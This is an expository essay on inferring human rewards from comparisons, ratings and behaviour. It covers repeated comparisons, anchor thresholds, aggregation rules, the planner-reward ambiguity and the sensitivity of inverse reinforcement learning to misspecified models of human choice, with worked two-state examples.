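In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out how many times each person must repeat a comparison before the average rewards can be learned. They assume only that the rewards have a bounded range and that everyone has the same known level of noise, so different people's rewards need not be related.

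One of their estimators uses the harmonic numbers H₀ = 0 and Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. With the noise scaled as in the example above, a person who chooses A in W out of d comparisons gets an estimated preference for A of H_W − H_(d−W). If p is the person's probability of choosing A, the expected value of this estimate is

(p − (1−p)) + (p² − (1−p)²)/2 + … + (pᵈ − (1−p)ᵈ)/d.

These are the first d terms of an infinite series for log(p/(1−p)), which is the person's true preference. The missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows.

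In the 60–40 example, one answer per person gives an expected average of 0.07 in favour of A. The estimate favours A with up to 11 answers per person and B with 12 or more. With 50 answers per person, it favours B by 0.30, fairly close to the true value of 0.4.

If the average rewards of the two closest options differ by Δ, the number of repetitions needed grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better in the worst case. A more obvious method, which fits each person's preference within the permitted range and averages the results, needs repetitions in proportion to 1/Δ². It does worse because it cuts off estimates that are too high but keeps those that are too low.

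They also give a method that asks most people a few times and a few people many times, and gives the later answers extra weight to compensate. The average number of repetitions then stays constant however small Δ is. Current data still don't contain enough repeated answers. A dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare models' responses, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and these weren't repetitions of the same comparison. The theory also requires repeated answers to be independent, but someone who sees the same two responses a dozen times will probably remember how they answered before.

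Shirali and colleagues improve on the standard method using just two answers from each person. They use these to estimate how much choice probabilities vary between people, then correct approximately for differences in taste. In the 60–40 example, the correction reverses the ranking as it should, but it puts B ahead by 1.4 instead of the correct 0.4. A model that puts A ahead by 0.7 fits almost as well, predicting that A wins 53.3 per cent of comparisons when it actually wins 53.6. The correction is more reliable when people's preferences are weaker or closer together.

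### Labels and unanimous answers

A developer who knows each user's type and has one answer from every type for each comparison can learn the average reward exactly. Shirali and colleagues keep only the comparisons on which all the types agree. The odds that all the types choose A rather than B equal the exponential of the sum of their preferences for A over B, so the average can be recovered from the unanimous answers.

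Using only the comparisons on which everyone agrees can discard nearly all the data. Suppose three people favour A by 2 and two favour B by 4. All five choose B 7.4 times as often as all five choose A, which correctly implies an average lead of 0.4 for B. But they are unanimous in only about one comparison in 540.

Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, methods that train a language model directly on such comparisons, without first learning separate rewards, cannot avoid this waste. A developer can use all the answers by learning a reward for each type and averaging the results. This takes extra training and storage, as well as enough answers from each type, a requirement that shared features help to meet.

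### Ratings and thresholds

People could also rate each option on a numerical scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a reward to such ratings by least squares recovers the average, even if the developer doesn't know who gave which rating. In the 60–40 example, B's average rating would be 0.4 higher than A's, which is the correct difference. But the ratings have to measure reward on the same scale for everyone. If one person gives 5 out of 5 to anything acceptable and another almost never gives a 5, the average reflects how they use the scale as well as what they prefer.

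In a coarser kind of rating, people say only whether a response is good enough. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use such ratings to learn how much people disagree about a response as well as how good it is on average. They assume that each response's reward is normally distributed with mean r and standard deviation s. Comparisons alone can't determine r and s, because doubling every r and every s, or adding a constant to every r, leaves all the choice probabilities the same.

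Two thresholds, or anchors, resolve this. Suppose 84 per cent of judgements put a response above a threshold of 0, and 50 per cent put it above a threshold of 1. In a normal distribution, half the values lie above the mean, so the mean is 1. About 84 per cent lie above the point one standard deviation below the mean, so that point is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

Fang and colleagues report that their method improved reward models on four datasets with diverging preferences. However, the thresholds in their experiments came from other reward models or from language models used as judges. These thresholds are easy to obtain, but they set the scale by another model's output rather than by the judgments of the people who made the comparisons.

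The normal distribution is also a strong assumption. It implies that an option that wins more than half its comparisons against another has the higher mean. In the 60–40 example, comparisons would put A ahead whatever its standard deviation, but accurate thresholds could put B ahead. The anchors would then conflict with the comparisons instead of completing them.

### Choosing how to combine rewards

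A developer who learned everyone's rewards would still have to choose a rule for combining them. In the 60–40 example, majority voting selects A and averaging the rewards selects B. More data can show how large each group is and how its members choose, but not which rule is fairer. Shirali and colleagues prefer averaging because it weights everyone equally, but they call the choice a social and policy question and note that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

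The gaps in the data affect which rules a developer can use. Comparisons never reveal the constant in each person's reward, but a rule that maximises the lowest reward, as MaxMin-RLHF does, depends on it. Suppose the larger group's rewards are 2 for A and 0 for B, and the smaller group's are 0 for A and 4 for B. Adding 10 to the smaller group's rewards makes the rule select A, while adding 10 to the larger group's makes it select B. Shirali and colleagues prove that a rule must be a weighted sum, apart from a constant, if it combines only people's rewards for the option in question and gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the data.

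Chidambaram and colleagues avoid the constants differently, by minimising the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is how much less it gets than it would from its favourite option, so any constant cancels. The smaller group's regret is 4 if A is chosen, and the larger group's is 2 if B is chosen, so their rule selects B.

Both the average and the largest regret still depend on comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Choices show that strength only relative to each person's λ, the weight on randomness. If the smaller group's λ is half the larger group's, exactly the same comparisons would mean that its preference is only as strong as the larger group's, and that A has the higher average reward.

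## When the assumed model of human choice is wrong

Misjudging λ, just one number in the choice model, can reverse a developer's ranking of two options. The results so far take the rest of the model as given, assuming that people are soft-optimal, are nearly optimal, or answer comparisons as Bradley–Terry predicts. But people also make systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, but an observer who blames impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

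Skalse cites evidence that human demonstrations differ detectably from data generated by the standard choice models, and argues that no model will ever be free of such errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains. It therefore matters how much harm a wrong model does, and whether observing more varied people reduces or increases that harm.

### Behaviour determines only a pair

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without assuming any choice model. They use the term "planner" for the rule that turns a person's reward into a policy, including all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy, so every pair of planner and reward that produces it is a possible explanation.

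Armstrong and Mindermann first observe that behaviour alone rules out no reward. For any reward, some planner produces the observed policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and return that policy. Every number in the reward is therefore free, whereas potential shaping left only one free number per state. More data from the same person don't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly.

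The natural response is to choose the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when many theories fit. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Running a planner on a reward produces the policy, and the instruction to do so is short, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this limit, because each needs only the policy and a little extra code:

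- a planner that always returns the observed policy, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else

The correct pair also has a counterpart in which the reward has the opposite sign and the planner reverses it back before planning. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and describing them takes hardly any code. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person most wants from what they most want to avoid.

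Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with an informal argument, that any pair we would find reasonable is probably more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable pair would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why it sways them more for chocolate than for wine. Their conclusion doesn't depend on this conjecture, because the mirror image is about as simple as the correct pair.

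Complexity also depends on the programming language, and the proofs cover only languages that can briefly express basic operations such as negation. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair has the shortest program, but choosing a language for that reason would require already knowing the correct pair.

### What variety rules out if people share a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann consider a single policy. Suppose instead that an observer watches many people in several environments, and that all of them share one planner, which maps an environment, a discount factor and a reward to a policy. Each person's reward is the same in every environment. The tests below are original and derived from these definitions, except where a source is cited.

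A planner that ignores the reward must return the same policy for everyone with the same environment and discount factor. Ann and Cara share both, but Cara stays in state 2 only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for Ann, so their behaviour rules out this planner. Watching Ann alone in many environments would not have ruled it out, because the planner could return a different policy for each environment.

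A planner that looks only at immediate reward can explain Ann and Cara by giving them different rewards. But if Ann's reward is fixed, this planner has to return the same policy for her whatever the transition probabilities are. Suppose "go" stops working in state 2 and leaves her where she is. Choosing it no longer takes her away from a state she values, so she chooses "stay" there only 73 per cent of the time. The change from 79 per cent rules the planner out. (Ben would behave the same way before and after the change, because he really does ignore the future.)

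The reversed planner passes both tests. It gives Ann a reward of −1 for staying in state 2 and Cara a reward of −1 for leaving either state, and it assumes both seek the lowest total. Reversing both the reward and the goal leaves behaviour unchanged for every reward in every environment, so observing more people can't rule out this explanation. Shah and colleagues make the same point about an optimal demonstrator observed on several tasks.

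| Shared planner | Two people behave differently in one environment | One person's behaviour changes with the dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward | Ruled out | Fits |
| Looks only at immediate reward | Fits | Ruled out |
| Reversed, with every reward negated | Fits | Fits |

Negation is the most harmful example of a more general problem. The observer can apply any one-to-one rule to everyone's reward and still explain their behaviour, as long as the planner undoes the rule before planning. One such rule swaps the rewards for "stay" and "go" in every state. Ann then seems to want to leave state 2, and the shared planner seems to use each action's reward for the other. This explanation also fits everyone's behaviour in every environment, and it is nearly as simple as the correct one.

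Sharing a planner still narrows the possibilities. If fifty people each had their own planner, the observer could reverse the sign of each person's reward independently, which gives 2⁵⁰ combinations of signs. With a shared planner, the signs must change together, so only two combinations remain. Knowing what one person likes would then settle the sign for all fifty.

### Assumptions from outside the data

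Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions can't come from observation alone. People must already share some of them, because they judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. One example is soft-optimality, the assumption that people take better actions more often, which excludes the mirror image.

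In one of their examples, a weak assumption is enough to separate two explanations of the same behaviour. Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and believe, from the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would distinguish these explanations if we assume that she acts sensibly on her beliefs. Without that assumption, even if she made a call she knew would lose, she might still be trying to win money and doing it badly.

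Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from behaviour on many tasks. They used artificial demonstrators moving around small grids, some overconfident, underconfident, short-sighted or inconsistent over time. A neural network took a map and a reward as input and predicted the demonstrator's policy. In one version, the rewards for some tasks were known. The network learned the demonstrator's biases from those tasks, and the method then adjusted its estimates of the other tasks' rewards until the network's predictions matched the observed behaviour. In another, no rewards were known, but the method pushed the network towards optimal planning.

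Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but even when some rewards were known, this benefit was much smaller than the loss from replacing exact planning with a network that approximated it. A better network might reduce the loss, but no network could remove the need for known rewards or an assumption of competence. Shah and colleagues also point out that people may have different biases on different tasks. If so, known rewards on one task are less informative about the others.

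### Which wrong models still give a usable reward

An analyst can sometimes infer a useful reward despite assuming the wrong model of human choice. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly when the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, and when it ranks all policies in the same order.

The analysis covers Boltzmann-rational people as well as strict maximisers and soft-optimal people. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the total reward they would get by taking that action and choosing optimally from then on. A soft-optimal person's Q also includes the bonus for randomness in later steps.

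| Assumed model | Correct optimal policies | Correct ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strict maximiser | Only if the model is right | Not guaranteed even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | If people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often | If only λ is wrong |
| Soft-optimal | No simple condition | If only λ is wrong |

The Boltzmann-rational model is the most robust to wrong assumptions about human error because it ranks the most frequent action as the best. Even if a person's mistakes follow a completely different pattern from the model's, the best action is still identified correctly as long as the person chooses it more often than they make any one mistake. The ranking of the other actions may be wrong, since it depends on how often people make each mistake.

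These guarantees apply only to the environment where the observer watched the person. They also fail if the observer assumes the wrong transition probabilities or, as with Ann, the wrong discount factor.

Inferring a reward function from comparisons between stretches of behaviour also requires a choice model. The usual model assumes that people prefer the stretch with the higher total reward. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people instead compare regret, which is how far each stretch falls short of the best possible behaviour.

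The two models predict different choices even for single steps in the two-state world. Going from state 1 and staying there both earn 0, so someone who compares rewards chooses each half the time. But going is optimal and staying reduces total reward by 0.5, so someone who compares regret prefers going in 62 per cent of comparisons. They are also indifferent between going from state 1 and staying in state 2, since both are optimal, although only staying in state 2 earns a reward.

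An observer who treats these answers as comparisons of reward will infer rewards of −0.5 for staying in state 1, −1.5 for leaving state 2, and 0 for the other two actions. This differs from the true reward by potential shaping, with v = (−1, −2). The wrong choice model therefore brings back an ambiguity that comparisons can otherwise remove.

Variety in circumstances can help here. Regret depends on the future, so in state 1 Ann would rather go than stay, while Ben, who ignores the future, is indifferent. Under a model in which people compare rewards, they would agree. So if the observer knows they share a goal, their disagreement is evidence for the regret model. But for single responses to the same prompt, the two models predict the same choices, because both depend only on the difference in reward.

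### Small errors in the choice model

A choice model that is nearly right can still give a reward that is far from the true one, as Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two rewards after removing differences in scale and shaping. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they are exact opposites. For any choice model in which policies change continuously with rewards, including the soft-optimal one, an arbitrarily small error in the policy can produce a distance arbitrarily close to 1.

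When someone hardly cares about the outcome, a small deviation from the assumed model of choice can reverse the inferred preference. A soft-optimal person who earns 0.01 for staying in state 2 stays 50.3 per cent of the time, while one who loses 0.01 stays 49.7 per cent of the time, so a deviation of 0.6 percentage points can make one look like the other. For Ann, who cares much more, the same deviation would change the log-odds of staying by only about 0.04.

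Skalse and Abate prove similar results for slightly wrong discount factors and transition probabilities. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a win or a loss, and a person is indifferent between this action and one that earns nothing. An observer who thinks the chance of winning is 50.1 per cent could explain the indifference with rewards of 499 for winning and −501 for losing. At the true odds, those rewards average −1. Rewards a thousand times larger fit just as well and average −1,000, so any error in the odds, however small, allows an arbitrarily large error in the reward. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of these problems, if the true reward satisfies the restriction.

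Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a negative and a positive result. The negative result concerns continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any dataset, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the observer's model predicts, but whose reward the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person inexplicably likes the exact actions in the dataset, within intervals so narrow that the policy as a whole hardly changes. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice.

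Their positive result assumes that a single reward fits the data best, and that the likelihood falls steeply enough as the reward moves away from it. This condition, called strong log-concavity, implies roughly that if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. The bound is then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · D,

where c measures how steeply the likelihood falls. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here means the average log-likelihood lost by predicting people's choices with the assumed model instead of the true one. Halving D halves the bound.

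With unlimited data, the fitted reward predicts people's choices under the assumed model better than the true reward does, by at least c/2 times the squared error. This advantage can't exceed D, because nothing predicts the choices better than the true model with the true reward. The squared error is therefore at most 2D/c.

The size of c matters a lot. Suppose someone chooses the better of two options one percentage point less often than the model predicts. If the true difference in reward is 1, the observer will estimate it as 0.95. If the true difference is 5, the estimate will be 4.08, because the model predicts very few mistakes at that difference, so one extra mistake per hundred choices lowers the estimate much more.

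Skalse and Abate (2024) object that there is rarely a single best-fitting reward and that it is unclear when strong log-concavity holds. Varied circumstances can answer the first objection by leaving only the constant undetermined. But when people's circumstances are almost the same, the likelihood barely falls as the reward moves away from the best fit in some directions, so c is small and the bound is weak. Very similar circumstances therefore magnify errors in the choice model as well as sampling errors.

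Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in a computer game where players land a spacecraft on a pad. They collected games from ten people, trained a policy to imitate them, and then inferred the pad's position using choice models that ranged from nearly optimal play to something closer to the imitated behaviour. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model became more accurate, without sudden failures. This is encouraging, but the position was a single number, so the test involved none of the ambiguity that makes most rewards hard to infer.

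### Combining people under a wrong model

A mistake in the assumed model of choice that does no harm with one person can become serious when the observer combines the behaviour of several people. The examples in this section are original calculations for the two-state world.

Suppose Ben chooses more carelessly than the observer thinks, with a λ of 2 instead of 1. If the observer were inferring a reward from Ben's behaviour alone, this mistake would be harmless, because it would change only the reward's scale. But Ben's log-odds of staying in state 2 are now 0.5 instead of 1, while his log-odds of going from state 1 are still 0. Ann's log-odds therefore exceed his by 0.35 in state 1 and by 0.85 in state 2. If they shared a reward and both had a λ of 1, the excess would be the same in both states, as it was before. Since it isn't, no reward fits both people under the observer's assumptions,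 and the feasible set is empty.

If the set is empty, one of the observer's assumptions is false, but the observer can't tell which. Ann and Ben may want different things, or the observer may have misjudged Ben's λ or either person's discount factor.

The observer could respond by estimating Ben's λ. Only a value of 2 makes the excess equal in both states, so the estimate would be correct. However, the two people's behaviour supplies only one more equation than is needed to find the reward, and estimating λ uses that equation. If Ben's λ were really 1 and he wanted something different, the observer would in most cases still find a value that fitted, and could not notice the mistake. The observer would need another person or another environment to check the model again.

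In practice, sampling error prevents any reward from fitting exactly, so the observer has to judge whether the misfit is too large to be due to chance. Methods that search for the best-fitting reward return an answer however bad the fit is, so an observer who doesn't check the fit will miss evidence that the assumed model of choice is wrong.

Sometimes nothing shows that the model is wrong. Suppose Ben's λ is 1 after all, but his machine preselects the action leading to state 2, while Ann's preselects nothing. The preselection raises Ben's log-odds of taking that action by 0.70 without changing what he wants. Ann's log-odds are now 0.35 lower than Ben's in both states, so the equations are consistent and have a unique solution, apart from the constant. The table compares this solution with the true reward, with the reward for staying in state 1 set to 0.

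| | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, go | 0 | 0.70 |
| State 2, stay | 1 | 0.30 |
| State 2, go | 0 | −1.40 |

The inferred reward fits both people's behaviour perfectly, and the rank condition still holds. But this reward implies that Ann values state 1 more than state 2, when in fact she values state 2 more. As when their goals differed, adding Ben has removed the true reward from the candidates. Because only one candidate remains, the observer could easily become too confident.

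If the assumed model of human choice is wrong, the observer notices the error only when no reward would make the model fit the observed behaviour. Otherwise, the observer mistakes the effects of the error for preferences. Observing more people in more varied circumstances generally makes the error easier to notice, because the same false reward has to explain more behaviour. The error is harder to notice if the model allows each person their own reward or their own λ.

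### Biases that everyone shares

Suppose Ann's machine now also preselects the action leading to state 2, and she doesn't take this into account when planning. This changes her log-odds by the same amount as Ben's, so the effect cancels in the difference between them. The equations agree again, and the observer correctly infers how much more Ann values state 2. But the observer also infers that leaving state 1 earns 0.70 more than staying there. In fact both earn nothing, but nobody's behaviour contradicts the inference.

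Data from people with different goals doesn't reveal such a bias either. Suppose people who compare a language model's responses tend to choose longer ones because these look more thorough, even when they don't prefer them on reflection. If one person's true weight on length is −0.2 and another's is 0.5, and the bias adds 0.3 to both, the developer will infer 0.1 and 0.8, so the first person will seem to like long answers slightly but actually dislikes them. Because everyone's inferred weight is 0.3 too high, whatever they want, a model with shared features and personal weights fits the choices perfectly, and the bias looks like a taste for length that everyone shares.

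The landing game may be an example with real people. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways to reach the pad. An observer who assumed they were competent might conclude that they were aiming for a nearer spot. Observing more players with the same weakness would make that conclusion look more certain, and moving the pad would only produce more crashes short of it.

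Biases can make a reward easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. They inferred each person's reward from 64 possibilities, using a correct model of the bias. Every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses made the reward easier to infer, at some strength, than perfectly rational behaviour did.

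The paper's example is a driver who may or may not like speed. A rational driver merges the same way in either case. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, while one who doesn't stays in lane, so short-sightedness reveals the driver's preference. This is a comparison with flawless behaviour, which reveals little, and ordinary random mistakes also helped. Still, the result suggests that people with different biases can be as informative as people in different circumstances. Ben's short-sightedness, for example, helped to identify the reward he shares with Ann.

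But this requires the observer to know about the bias. When Chan and colleagues modelled a biased person as someone who made only random mistakes, the inferred reward could be worse than the observer's guess before seeing any behaviour. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one who assumed random mistakes.

The observer can sometimes expose a shared bias by varying its cause. If Ben's machine preselects the action leading to state 1 on half of his visits, his log-odds of going from state 1 will be −0.70 on those visits and 0.70 on the others. His preferences haven't changed, so the machine must cause the difference, and the average of 0 correctly shows that he is indifferent. This method needs only one person, but someone must first suspect that the machine affects his choices.
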